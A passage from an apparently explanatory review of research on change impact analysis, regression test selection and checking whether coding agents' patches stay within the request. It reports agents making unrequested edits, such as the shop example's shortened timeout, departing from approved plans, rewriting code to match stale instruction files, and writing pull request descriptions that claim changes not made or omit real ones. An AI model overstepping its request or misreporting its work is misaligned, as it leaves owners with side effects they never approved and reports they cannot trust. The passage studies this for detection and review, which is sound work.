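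ATHENA uses a neural network trained on code to turn each function into a list of numbers. It then combines those numbers with those of functions that are connected to it by calls or belong to the same class, and ranks all functions by their similarity to the starting one. In 81% of the tasks, at least one of the top ten functions was correct. Mean average precision, which also depends on how highly the tool ranks the other correct functions, was only 35%.

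Yadavally and Nguyen argue that such tools ignore the purpose of a change. The same function may need different companion edits for a bug fix than for a new feature. Their tool, Ripple, therefore also reads the bug report. It first collects a broad set of functions from the commit history and the dependency graph. One language-model prompt then produces a plan for the change, and another uses the plan to choose functions from the set. Ripple repeats the choice several times and keeps only the functions chosen every time. They compared it with other methods on 100 commits from Alexandria:

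| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-change history | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Dependency graph | 7.6% | 64.7% | 11.1% |
| Similar wording in the code | 11.9% | 25.2% | 13.1% |
| ATHENA | 18.0% | 31.2% | 17.9% |
| Ripple with GPT-4o | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |

The dependency graph's precision is far below the 59% that Musco and colleagues reported for the basic call graph, partly because most functions that depend on a change do not need an edit. Unlike the call graph, the dependency graph also includes every function in the same class.

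Without the plan, Ripple's F1 fell to 17.2%, which suggests that knowing the purpose of a change helps. Even with the plan, Ripple found none of the other edited functions in 31 of the 100 commits. The test may be easier than real use, because the researchers started from the edited function with the most links to the others. When a language model instead picked the starting function from the bug report, F1 fell to 20.6%.

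GPT-5 did much worse without any prior analysis. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) gave it the names of the starting changes in 40 Java commits and asked what else had to change. Its median F1 was zero, so it named no correct items for at least half of the commits. Including the text of the starting changes left the median at zero but raised the upper quartile from 0.22 to 0.40.

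This result doesn't show that GPT-5 is unable to reason about impact, because the model could read the code only by searching the web for the project's GitHub pages. An answer also counted only if it gave the exact full name, including enclosing classes and parameter types. A coding agent that can search the files on disk doesn't have the same difficulty reading the code or the same reason to get names wrong.

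The same group improved on this in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026). They labelled 1,931 edited items, mostly functions, fields and classes, in 263 commits. Each item is labelled as a seed (an edit that carries out the bug fix), impacted (an edit that the seed makes necessary) or unrelated. Their tool, katIA, lists everything directly linked to the seeds, then has a language model remove wrong items and add missing ones. The list alone had a precision of 15.8%, a recall of 23.5% and an F1 of 14.6%. A single prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised F1 to 22.4%, and dividing the work among three prompts raised it to 29.1%.

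katIA still missed about two thirds of the impacted edits. Its language model saw the bug report, the seeds and the list, but could not open the rest of the project. The models in all these tests are also old by late 2026, so the scores say more about the difficulty of the task than about what the best current models can do.

### Agents that can search the project

Lin and colleagues gave agents access to the whole repository and tested them on a related task: finding the functions that would need to change to fix a reported bug. On 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, OpenAI's Codex used ordinary text search and included all the right functions in its top five guesses 83.2% of the time. An agent built around a dependency graph did so 59.5% of the time with the same model.

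Adding the call graph to the code as comments, such as a list of callers above each function, improved Codex's result by only 2.2 percentage points but roughly halved the variation between repeated runs. In a small trial that instead offered the call graph as an optional tool, the agent rarely used it.

A good text search may therefore find many of the links that a graph would provide. But finding a bug is different from finding the effects of a fix, because a bug report often shares words with the faulty code. Searching for words from the shop owner's request about carts would not lead the agent to invoices. To find them, the agent would have to search for `round_price` and read each place that uses it.

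Two newer benchmarks are closer to impact analysis. One task in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) is to find the other files an edit affects, given the edit and its purpose. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) scores coding agents on finding the tests that need attention after a change. Both take their correct answers from what developers changed, so they too measure the ability to find companion edits rather than side effects.

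Some tools for agents also search for impact only after certain kinds of edit. *StateHarness* (2026) describes a system that shows an agent possibly affected code, tests and documents when the agent changes a function's signature (its name and parameters) or deletes a file. Edits inside a function's body normally don't trigger the search. This approach works for the version of the shop patch with the required argument, where the callers need edits. Unit A changes only the body of `money.round_price`, so the system normally wouldn't search for its effect on the invoices.

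### Using the graph to find unneeded edits

Reviewers of agents' patches can also use impact prediction in reverse. If an edited function has no predicted connection to the requested change, the edit may be unneeded. With E for the set of edited functions, s for the function that carries out the request, and I(s) for everything that a change to s is predicted to affect, the suspects are

suspects = E − {s} − I(s)

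In the shop, E contains `money.round_price`, `cart.total` and `http.fetch`. If s is `money.round_price`, then I(s) contains its four direct and indirect callers, including `cart.total`. The only suspect is `http.fetch`, where the agent shortened the timeout. The check misses the unneeded variable rename in `cart.total` because that function belongs in I(s).

The result depends heavily on choosing the right s. If a tool took `http.fetch` as the requested change, it would flag the two cart-related edits instead. I(s) should also include the functions that s calls, because a fix may need to change one of them.

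The nearest evidence on how well this would work comes from Stengg and colleagues' labels, which suggest that people can recognise unrelated edits fairly well. When three researchers labelled the same commits independently, their sets of unrelated edits overlapped by 67% on average, compared with about 50% for seeds and for impacted edits. But Stengg and colleagues tested katIA only on finding impacted edits, not unrelated ones.

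Their figures still allow a rough estimate. Apart from the seeds, the data contain 1,327 impacted edits and 106 unrelated ones. If katIA's best version finds 34% of the impacted edits, about 880 legitimate edits fall outside its predicted set and would be flagged. Even if all 106 unrelated edits were flagged too, they would make up only about 11% of the flagged edits, barely better than the 7% expected from picking edits at random. With a broader predicted set, fewer legitimate edits would be flagged. The set that Ripple collects before its language model narrows it down contained 77% of the developers' other edits. At that recall, up to 26% of the flagged edits would be unrelated, though a broader set is also more likely to include some of the unrelated edits, which would then not be flagged.

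These estimates come from human developers' commits, from which other researchers had already removed most unrelated changes. Agents' patches contain more unneeded code, so a larger share of the suspects should be correct. However, about 57% of the code units that Goel and colleagues' revert test identified as unneeded were inside functions the developers had also changed. Those functions would normally belong to the requested change's impact set, so a check on whole functions would miss most of the unneeded code.

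## Which tests does a change put at risk, and how often is the choice wrong?

A dependency graph lists functions that a patch may affect, but someone still has to run them to see whether their behavior changed. The project's existing tests are the obvious place to start, though running all of them can be slow. The full test suite of SymPy, the mathematics library, takes about 23 minutes. Regression test selection means running only the existing tests whose results a change could alter.

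A test selection is unsafe if it leaves out a test whose result would change, because a regression may then go unnoticed. It is imprecise if it includes a test whose result could not change, which wastes time.

In the shop, seven of the ten tests run at least one edited function: two for the cart, two for invoices, and one each for checkout, tax and shipping. The tests for login, search and mail run none of the edited code, so skipping them is safe. Of the seven, only the task's own cart test, which used to fail, gives a different result after the patch. A perfect selection would contain only that test, but a tool could hardly rule out the other six without running them.

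### When a selection is provably safe

Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, explain why tools settle for running too many tests. They describe three sets of tests, each contained in the next:

tests that expose a fault ⊆ tests whose output changes ⊆ tests that run changed code

No algorithm can always identify the first set or the second. Identifying the third exactly is possible but can take impractically long, so a usable tool selects a somewhat larger set that is sure to contain it. ("Running changed code" here includes having run code that the patch deleted.) Such a selection includes every test that can expose a fault if three conditions hold:

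1. Every test finished and gave the correct output on the old version.
2. Somebody can tell which tests the change has made obsolete, because they use an input that is no longer valid or expect an output that is no longer right.
3. Nothing except the code differs between the old run and the new one.

The second condition depends on the scope of the request. Suppose one invoice test did use the amount 2.345 and expected 2.34. It would fail under the new rounding rule. For the original shop owner, the failure would expose a side effect, but for the second owner, who assumes that invoices match the cart, the test would be obsolete and need updating. A selection tool can make sure that the test runs, but it can't determine which case applies.

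The third condition often fails in practice. Rothermel and Harrold give the example of moving a program to a computer with less memory, where a test may fail even though it runs no changed code. Timing, randomness and outside services can also cause such failures.

Rothermel and Harrold's later paper, *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, gives an algorithm and proves it safe under conditions of this kind. The algorithm uses control flow graphs, which have a node for each statement and an edge wherever one statement can run directly after another. While the tests run on the old version, the tool records which edges each test crosses. It then walks through the old and new graphs side by side. Wherever it meets two statements that differ, it selects every test that crossed the edge leading there. If a patch changed only the bank-transfer wording on line 9 of `invoice.render`,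 the tool would select only the tests with an order above 1000.

### Recording which classes a test uses

Ekstazi, a tool for Java, tracks dependencies much more coarsely. For each test class, it records which compiled classes the tests use while running. When the code changes, it compares each class's checksum (a short fingerprint) with the old one and selects the tests that used a changed class. The checksum ignores debugging information, so reformatting a file does not trigger any tests.

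Coarse records take little computation but are imprecise. *Fine-Grained Assertion-Based Test Selection* (Gu and Mesbah, 2024) gives an example from the Java library Apache Commons Math, in which an edit changes how the `Complex` class negates a number. Selection by class runs all 138 tests in the matching test class, but the edit affects only seven of them. Gu and Mesbah's tool uses slicing to select individual assertions within a test, and it ran up to 23% faster than two existing tools.

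Even coarse selection can save a lot of time. *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET* (Vasic, Parvez and colleagues, 2017) reports that a version of Ekstazi for Microsoft's .NET platform cut testing time by 44% on open-source projects. On one Microsoft project, the tool saved 65%, on top of what the company's build system already saved by skipping unchanged modules.

### Selecting tests without running them

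Ekstazi needs records from an earlier run, which may not exist or may take a lot of time or compute to collect. A static tool instead reads the code and builds a graph linking each class to the classes it mentions or inherits from. It then selects every test class with a path to a changed class.

*An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution* (Legunsen, Hariri and colleagues) compared the two approaches on 985 revisions of 22 Java projects. It also tested a static method that follows calls between functions, as in the previous section. The table gives averages over the projects, and the times include the analysis.

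| Method | Tests selected | Time, compared with running all tests | Revisions with a missed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekstazi | 20.6% | 68% | (used as the standard) |
| Static, by class | 29.4% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Static, by function | 43.8% | 695% | 10.6% |

Class-level static selection missed tests in only two revisions, but in one of them it selected no tests, although Ekstazi selected some. The true number of misses could be higher because the researchers treated Ekstazi's selection as correct, so a test that both tools wrongly skipped would not count as a miss.

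The saving averages about a third but varies widely between projects. On Commons Math, where a full run takes nearly two minutes, both class-level methods took about a fifth of that time. On the five projects with the fastest test suites, all under five seconds, Ekstazi took longer on average than running every test.

The function-level method's poor result surprised the researchers, since a finer analysis should be more precise. Library calls cause much of the problem. A test that compares two values calls a library function, which may print them by calling `toString`. The analysis can't determine which class of object will be printed, so it treats the test as if it might run the `toString` of any class in the project. For one revision of a file-upload library, it therefore selected all 12 tests, while Ekstazi selected six and the class-level method selected seven.

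Leaving libraries out of the graph makes the analysis faster but misses tests that reach the project's code through a library. Including libraries is rarely practical. For one small project, it increased the time needed for one type of call graph from about four times that of a full test run to 813 times. *Hybrid Regression Test Selection by Integrating File and Method Dependences* (2024) describes a compromise that adds a function-level graph to Ekstazi's records, which gains precision without missing calls from libraries back into the project's code.

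Three of the researchers later built STARTS, a tool that selects tests from static dependencies between files. Both STARTS and Ekstazi select tests even for edits that cannot change behaviour, such as many refactorings. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes*, made the two tools ignore such edits. Ekstazi then selected 41.7% fewer tests and STARTS 31.8% fewer, with no loss in safety.

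### Why reflection breaks static selection

One of the two revisions in which class-level static selection missed tests was in Commons Math, and the cause was reflection. A shared test function takes a class name ending in "StepInterpolator", replaces that ending with "Integrator", and creates an object of the class with the resulting name. The integrator's name appears nowhere in the test code, so the graph has no edge to it. When a developer changed the parent class of all the integrators, the static tool left out nine tests that depended on that class. Ekstazi selected them because it had recorded the integrators the tests used.

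A static tool could avoid such misses by assuming that a reflective call may create any class. That would be safe, but every test that can reach such a call would depend on the whole project, so selection would save little. The tool could instead record reflective calls while the tests run. This slows the tests down and gives up the main advantage of static selection, which is that it needs no earlier run. The record also covers only what the program did in those runs.

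### Matching names in Python

Python makes both call graphs and file-level records less useful. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a comparison in which a leading call-graph tool failed on 11 of 50 Python projects and found only 49% of the observed calls in the other 39. File-level records select too many tests because importing one Python module also runs the start-up files of the packages that contain it, and these import further modules. In the ten projects studied, the average test file imported 83% of all source files, and every test imported the same 81%, so an edit to any of those shared files selects every test.

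Their tool, NameRTS, doesn't try to work out which function a call will run. It assumes that a name may refer to anything in the project defined under that name. Its graph has two kinds of node, one for names and one for pieces of code (functions, classes, shared variables and code that runs on import). An edge leads from each name to every piece of code with that name, and from each piece of code to every outside name it uses. For each test file, the tool works as follows:

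1. Collect the names that the test file uses, along with names used by code that runs on import.
2. Find all the code defined under those names, considering only files that the test imports. A function inside a class counts only if the search has also reached the class's name.
3. Add the names that this code uses, and repeat until no new names turn up.
4. Select the test file if the search has reached any code that the patch changed.

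The shop's invoice tests use the name `render`, which leads to `invoice.render`. That function uses the name `round_price`, which leads to the edited `money.round_price`, so the tool selects the tests. The method can also select too many tests. If `mail.send` contained the call `inbox.fetch()`, the name `fetch` would also lead to the edited `http.fetch`, and the tool might select the mail test even though sending mail doesn't use that function.

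A common name can lead to dozens of functions, each of which uses more names, until the search has reached most of the project. NameRTS limits this in two ways. First, for the 500 function names that lead to the most other names, it follows only functions that the test ran in an earlier run, with some exceptions, such as newly added functions. This is safe in principle because a test behaves as it did before until it reaches changed code, and by then the tool has already selected it. Second, it uses context to narrow the search. If a function refers to `self.total`, for example, the search looks for `total` only in that function's class and related classes. Together, the limits raised the share of test files the tool could skip from 44% to 70%, and nearly all of the gain came from the first.

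To handle reflection, NameRTS replaces built-in functions such as `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, with versions that record the name and add it to the test's list for future runs. It doesn't track code that a program assembles as text and then executes, which the researchers consider rare in practice and too demanding to analyse.

NameRTS's developers evaluated it on 500 commits, 50 from each of ten projects with between 12,000 and 426,000 lines of code. Seven of the projects also appear in SWE-bench. To find which test files should be selected for each commit, they added logging to every edited function and recorded which test files ran it. They compared NameRTS with BabelRTS, an existing tool that reads file dependencies from the code, and with EkstaP, their own Python tool based on Ekstazi's approach.

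| | NameRTS | BabelRTS | EkstaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test files skipped | 69.9% | 28.4% | 7.4% |
| Selected test files that were affected | 66.7% | 24.3% | 20.8% |
| Testing time saved | 45.6% | 22.0% | 3.1% |
| Commits with no missed test file | 99.6% | 76.6% | 100% |

A perfect selection would have skipped 80.7% of the test files, so NameRTS achieved most of the possible reduction. It missed tests in two commits. In one, an earlier test had left a value in a shared cache, so a later test skipped a function it would otherwise have run, which made the tool's records wrong. In the other, an outside library called back into the project, which also causes problems for function-level selection in Java.

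Skipping many tests is of little use if the tool also skips tests that the change affects. In matplotlib, a plotting library, BabelRTS wrongly assumed that the code was in the project's main directory, and it missed affected tests in 43 of the 50 commits. It skipped 97.6% of the test files, which looks like the best result in the study if only savings are counted.

NameRTS adds overhead of about 10% of a full run's time, including the recording and one complete run at the start. On average, the time saved covers this overhead after five commits. NameRTS saved 79% of the testing time for pvlib, a solar-energy library, but only 10% for the documentation tool Sphinx, even though it skipped half of Sphinx's test files.

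The precision of 66.7% would be lower under a stricter definition of an affected test file. Wang and colleagues count a test file as affected if it runs an edited function, even if no result changes, so the shop's tax test would count although its result cannot change. The evaluation also left out commits that changed no Python source file, and NameRTS analyses only Python code. If Unit C had shortened the timeout in a settings file, that analysis would have given no basis for selecting the shipping test.

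These results suggest that graders of agents' patches could feasibly check for regressions more widely than SWE-bench does. With NameRTS, a grader could probably run nearly all the tests that reach the patched code, in roughly half the time of a full run.

### Predicting which tests will fail

Some companies have more tests than they can run on every change, even after discarding those with no link to the edited code. Learned selection, such as the predictive test selection that Facebook engineers described in 2019, runs only the tests that seem likely to fail. Wang and colleagues note that these methods predict from past data, such as coverage and failure patterns, and don't guarantee safety.

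A team can still measure how often such a method errs by taking past changes for which it ran all the tests and counting the failures the model would have missed. It can then set the threshold where the miss rate seems acceptable. That rate applies only as long as new changes resemble the old ones, so a team that trained its model on people's edits should measure again on agents' patches, where the mistakes may be different.

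A low overall miss rate is also less reassuring for side effects than for ordinary bugs. A model that learns from past failures will tend to rank a test low if it has never failed after a similar edit. Suppose the shop's developers had only ever changed the rounding function together with the cart. The model would have learned to run the cart tests, and it might skip the invoice tests, the ones that matter for this patch.

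### What the selected tests show about scope

Most projects name and group their tests by feature, so a list of selected tests gives a rough summary of the features that a patch touches. The list is more useful when a tool produces it separately for each unit of the patch:

| Unit | Selected tests | Features outside cart and checkout |
|---|---|---|
| A: new rounding rule | 2 cart, 1 checkout, 2 invoice, 1 tax | invoices, tax |
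| B: renamed variable | 2 cart, 1 checkout | none |
| C: shorter timeout | 1 shipping | shipping |

Of the seven tests selected for the whole patch, four are outside the cart and checkout. All seven pass, because neither invoice test uses an amount with half a cent and the fake server in the shipping test responds immediately. A reviewer who sees only the results will find nothing wrong, but the list of selected tests gives them a reason to ask why a request about cart totals involves invoices, tax and shipping. That suspicion is right for invoices and shipping but wrong for tax, so the list does as well here as the call graph did.

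Unit C stands out most clearly because its only selected test has nothing in common with the tests for the requested change. It also stood out most clearly in the call-graph check for unneeded edits.

The list has two weaknesses that the example doesn't show. First, it will include some features unrelated to the patch, because about a third of the test files selected by a tool like NameRTS never run the edited code. Logging which edited functions each test runs can remove these features, and it adds little overhead if the tests are going to run anyway. Second, the list can't include features that have no tests, which is harder to fix. If nobody had written a shipping test, the selection for Unit C would be empty, just as it would be if the edit affected nothing. A tool should therefore also report edited functions that no test reaches.

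### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It violates the third of Rothermel and Harrold's conditions, and it makes any single result hard to interpret. If each of k tests has an independent 1% chance of failing for no good reason, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of a false alarm is 87% when running 200 tests. Selecting only 60 of them lowers it to 45%, so selection reduces false alarms as well as running time. But nondeterminism can also make a tool like Ekstazi miss a test. Legunsen and colleagues point out that a program that behaves differently from run to run may use classes that the recorded run did not.

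Many projects deal with flaky tests by rerunning each failure and accepting the patch if the test ever passes. This can hide real side effects. Suppose the shop's shipping test contacted a real server that takes between 5 and 30 seconds to answer one request in twenty. The test always passed with the old timeout, but it fails 5% of the time with Unit C's shorter one. If the project allows two reruns, all three attempts fail only about once in 8,000 patches, and the lost shipping quotes look like ordinary flakiness. A tester would have to run the test 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and would also need to run it repeatedly on the old version to check that the failures are new.

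### Thin coverage

Coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests run. High coverage would not have helped the shop, because its invoice tests run the edited rounding function but never on an amount that the two rules round differently. No selection of the existing tests can detect the change to invoices, so detecting it requires a new test.

Coverage figures can also be wrong when a project runs only selected tests. Suppose only one invoice test reaches the rounding function's code for refunds, and a patch to `invoice.render` stops that test from reaching it. The tool reruns the invoice tests, but its old coverage record is for the whole test suite and doesn't show which test ran which line. If the tool keeps the old record for the rounding function, it will report the refund code as tested when it no longer is, and if it discards the record, it will lose the coverage of lines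 that the cart tests still run.

To get a correct coverage figure, a tool also has to rerun the other tests that use the same classes as the selected tests. Wang, Wang and Nie (2024), in *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites*, built a tool that does this for Java. It ran about twice as many tests as Ekstazi but was still, on average, 1.86 times as fast as measuring the whole suite's coverage again.

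## How can a tool know what the request allowed?

An impact set shows that the shop patch reaches invoices and shipping. To call either effect out of scope, a tool also needs a record of what the owner allowed. It might use a list of files the agent may edit, a plan the owner approved, the text of the request, or the agent's description of its patch.

### Lists of permitted files

The simplest check compares the paths of edited files with a list of permitted paths. Over-reach-detector, a small open-source tool that its developer describes in the forum post *Cursor agent keeps editing files I didn't ask it to*, reports every edited file outside that list. If the list contains only the folder for a login feature, and the agent also edits a shared helper file and a retired copy of the login code, the tool reports both. It doesn't rely on a language model's judgment, so the result is the same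 every time.

The shop patch is harder. Suppose each module is one file. Unit A (the new rounding rule) edits `money.py`, Unit B (the rename) edits `cart.py`, and Unit C (the shorter timeout) edits `http.py`. If the owner permits edits to `cart.py` and `money.py`, the tool flags the timeout but allows the rounding edit. The invoices then change without warning, because the patch doesn't edit `invoice.py`.

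If the owner permits edits only to `cart.py`, the tool blocks the rounding edit. That suits the original owner, because the agent then has to apply the new rule inside `cart.total`. But the second owner assumes that invoices match the cart, and so needed the shared fix in `money.py`. Restricting edits to `cart.py` makes the agent more likely to write a patch that causes invoices and the cart to disagree. The restriction would also block the version with the required argument, which edits the invoice and tax files to keep their behaviour the same.

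File permissions are also too coarse to control which changes an agent makes inside a file it is allowed to edit. Do and colleagues tested Progent, which enforces such permissions while the agent works. They note that it cannot stop an agent from rewriting a docstring or changing a function's signature in such a file.

A list of features whose behaviour may change would fit the problem better. The owner could list the cart and checkout, and the tool could compare that list with the impact set instead of with the edited files. The tool would flag invoices and shipping, along with the usual false alarm on tax. But the owner would have to think of checkout in advance, and people who make short requests rarely think through every feature involved.

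### Approved plans

Many coding agents can write a plan before they edit anything. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files and runs read-only commands but does not edit source files. The developer can then ask for revisions or approve the plan. A plan describes the intended edits as well as listing files. A developer who reads "make `round_price` round half up" might ask what else uses that function, but many won't think to ask if the plan doesn't mention the other callers.

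Approval of a plan may also not show that the owner consented to everything in it. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six went through them quickly, for example by skimming or limiting their reading time. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to inspect the code later. If the owner approved a long plan that mentioned the shorter timeout on its third page, a checker would treat Unit C as permitted even if the owner never read that page.

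Agents don't always follow approved plans, either. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers each plan two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. Each developer planned one feature in the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, the researchers' own tool, which lets a reviewer comment on or reject individual assumptions and decisions. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without supervision. The developers had added 51 requirements that the researchers could check afterwards, and the agents met 42 of them. They met 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the others, but the two groups contained different kinds of requirements, so Waypoint may not explain the whole difference. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18 minutes on average in Waypoint and 8 in plan mode.

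All 32 implementations passed every test for the requested features, so those tests revealed none of the nine failures. In one case, the developer had asked for a shared data-access module so that the agent would not have to change 83 calls individually. The agent created the module, routed one call through it, and added separate filters for the rest across 34 files. Comparing the patch with the plan would expose those edits. Most of the failures, however, were omissions, such as tests or final checks the agent never carried out. The researchers did not count edits that went beyond a plan, so their study doesn't show how often agents make them.

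### The request and the evidence around it

A language model can compare each edit with the request. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, runs background checks that actions fit what the user asked for before automatically approving them. In the shop, such a check would probably flag the shorter timeout, since a request about cart totals doesn't involve remote servers. It could not determine whether invoices should change, because the two owners wrote the same request but wanted different things. Stating boundaries in the prompt would help, as the paired tests of overeager agents suggested, but owners can state only the boundaries they think of.

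An informal experiment in August 2026 tested how agents handle this problem. Agents had to add an "expedite" priority to a program with separate queues for returns and warehouse work, both of which used a shared function to interpret priorities. In one version, the ticket and a policy document limited the new priority to returns, so the right change was local to the returns queue. In another, they approved it for the whole platform, so the right change was in the shared function. In a third, nothing indicated where the priority should apply.

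The agents made the right kind of change in all 18 runs where the evidence showed whether it should be local or in the shared function. In the nine runs where the evidence did not show this, they asked for clarification in five and wrote code without asking in the other four. Two of those four patches were local and two changed the shared function, but all four passed every available test. A checker with only the request, the code and the test results could not have determined which pair was right.

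The experiment was very small. It had one hand-built scenario, and each version was run three times with each of three combinations of model and tools. Its designer decided beforehand that asking was the correct response to missing evidence, but some teams would prefer a reasonable guess to a delay. The evidence in the first two versions was explicit, so the results don't show whether agents can infer a boundary from less direct clues, such as how the code is organised.

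A checker could look for similar evidence in the shop's project, such as a design note that invoices must match the cart, but documents go out of date. For example, many projects keep instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, and developers may change the code without updating it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match an outdated AGENTS.md in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote code this way, and Codex CLI stopped doing so after a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code was added. A checker that relied on the outdated file to determine the scope would have approved all 20 rewrites.

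Comments from other agents are another unreliable source of information about what the request allowed. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a setup in which one agent writes a patch while others question it. The task was to add one option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. A reviewing agent asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. In response, the main agent added a `read()` method and removed an existing class variable. The issue required neither change, and the patch failed the hidden tests. Without the discussion, the agent had solved the task with a smaller patch. A checker that reads the whole conversation should treat suggestions from other agents differently from instructions from the owner.

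### The agent's own description

An agent usually describes its patch in the pull request. A checker can compare that description with the code and flag the shorter timeout as undisclosed if the description mentions only cart rounding. An honest description that includes the timeout helps a reviewer compare the patch with the request, but it doesn't show that the owner allowed the change.

Agents' descriptions mostly resemble their code. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. Agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. Agents' pull request descriptions matched the commit messages slightly less well than people's, at 0.86 against 0.88.

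These scores measure similarity of meaning and can miss an omission. The comparison for whole pull requests doesn't use the code, so if the commit message and the description both leave out the timeout, they can still match closely.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for clear mismatches between descriptions and code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their score combines three simple checks of whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent edited the kinds of files the description mentions, and whether the description's language fits the type of task. The score flagged 1.7% of the pull requests, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. On 600 hand-labelled examples, its precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.55, so the true rate is probably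 somewhat higher.

Among 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly wrong, the most common problem was claiming changes that the agent had not made (45.4%). Only 22.0% left out significant changes, which could hide a side effect. A score based on length and file types would be unlikely to detect one missing sentence about a timeout. *Agentic Refactoring* found that agents' commit messages often leave out refactoring, so small omissions are probably much more common than the 1.7% rate implies.

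Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that bad descriptions caused the rejections. Some of the flagged pull requests may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for empty patches and labels such as "WIP" (work in progress).

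### Splitting a patch by purpose

Change untangling sorts the edits in a patch into groups that each serve one purpose, so a tool can compare each group with the request. Researchers developed it mainly to clean up project histories, where a commit labelled as a bug fix may also contain a new feature.

Herzig and Zeller (2013), in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, describe a method that works as follows:

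1. Divide the change into small operations, each of which adds or deletes a function call or a function definition. Each operation starts as its own group.
2. Score how closely each pair of operations is related. The score depends on how far apart they are in the files and in the call graph, whether they use the same variable, and how often their files changed together in the past.
3. Merge the two most closely related groups, and repeat until the expected number of groups remains.

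The score for two groups P and Q is the highest score for any operation a in P and any operation b in Q:

score(P, Q) = max score(a, b)

In the shop, this approach would probably group the rounding rule with the rename, because `cart.total` calls `money.round_price`, and leave the timeout on its own. This grouping helps find Unit C, but it cannot separate the invoice side effect from the requested change, because the same edit causes both.

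Herzig and Zeller manually examined more than 7,000 changes in five Java projects and found that between 7% and 20% of bug fixes were tangled, depending on the project. These are minimum figures, because the researchers could not confidently classify most of the changes. To test their method, they combined changes that each had a single purpose and measured how many operations it put in the right group. The average was 79% for two purposes, 66% for three and 58% for four. Guessing would get about half right with two purposes. The researchers also gave the method the number of groups to make, which a tool checking an agent's patch would not have.

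Edits that depend on each other or are close together can still have different purposes. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C project in which one edit fixes the type of a variable and another corrects a wrong function name. Both edits involve the same variable, so a method based on dependences groups them together. Atomizer instead uses a language model to describe what each group of connected edits changed, how this affects the program and why the developer wanted it. It then groups edits with similar purposes and has the model review the groups and move any edits that don't belong.

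On 1,612 artificially tangled C# commits, Atomizer put 57.0% of the changed statements in the right group, compared with 50.5% for the best earlier method and 28.3% for Herzig and Zeller's. Herzig and Zeller's method had scored much higher in its own tests, which shows that these figures depend heavily on the data and on what the researchers count. On real commits that experts had labelled, Atomizer scored 61.6% for C# and 64.7% for Java. The main tests of Atomizer used GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

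People don't always agree on the right split either. In *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, four participants labelled each changed line according to whether it contributed to the bug fix. The researchers estimate that between 66% and 87% of changes to production code contributed to the fix. Participants actively disagreed on about 11% of lines, so there is no agreed answer to check a tool against for those lines.

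*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied untangling to real agent patches. Its tool, RucTangle, split 131 patches by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent into a median of eight commits each. RucTangle checks that the project's tests still load after each commit, and if they don't, it reorders, regroups or merges the commits. With other methods, between 21% and 37% of the commit histories contained at least one version that failed this check.

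Grouping edits first could also improve the revert test, which wrongly counts a rename as necessary when it spans two blocks. A tool that treated the rename as one change could revert both blocks together, and no test would fail.

A patch can serve eight purposes and still stay within the request. RucTangle's test patches came from long tasks that could require several new features, so the developers may have wanted most of the groups. Untangling separates the purposes, but the tool still has to compare each one with the request. Recent benchmarks give little help in measuring how well language models do this. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, found that only 1 of 31 datasets from the language-model era had a separate task for understanding a change, which includes untangling and impact analysis, compared with 16 of 60 earlier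 datasets.

### Disagreement over unrequested improvements

Even a perfect split would not show whether the agent should have included the rename. Herzig and Zeller think tangled changes "make sense and should not be forbidden". They argue that if a misleading method name caused a bug, renaming the method is part of the fix. Developers often refactor without being asked. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined patches for 128 Java issues that did not request refactoring, and found it in 36.7% of developers' patches and 21.4% of agents' patches. Added tests are even easier to defend, since those in Goel and colleagues' study caught bugs that the existing tests missed.

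In the GitHub post *The cost of saying yes has changed*, engineer Dalia Abuadas argues for more flexibility about small extra changes. Abuadas suggests that when a colleague asks for one, a team can often ask an agent for the smallest possible patch and judge the result, which may take less time than debating whether the change belongs. This applies only if someone can confidently review and maintain the code, and Abuadas would still refuse many easy changes that affect privacy, billing or compliance. The argument also depends on a person having chosen to try the extra change. If an agent adds one uninvited, the reviewer has to discover it.

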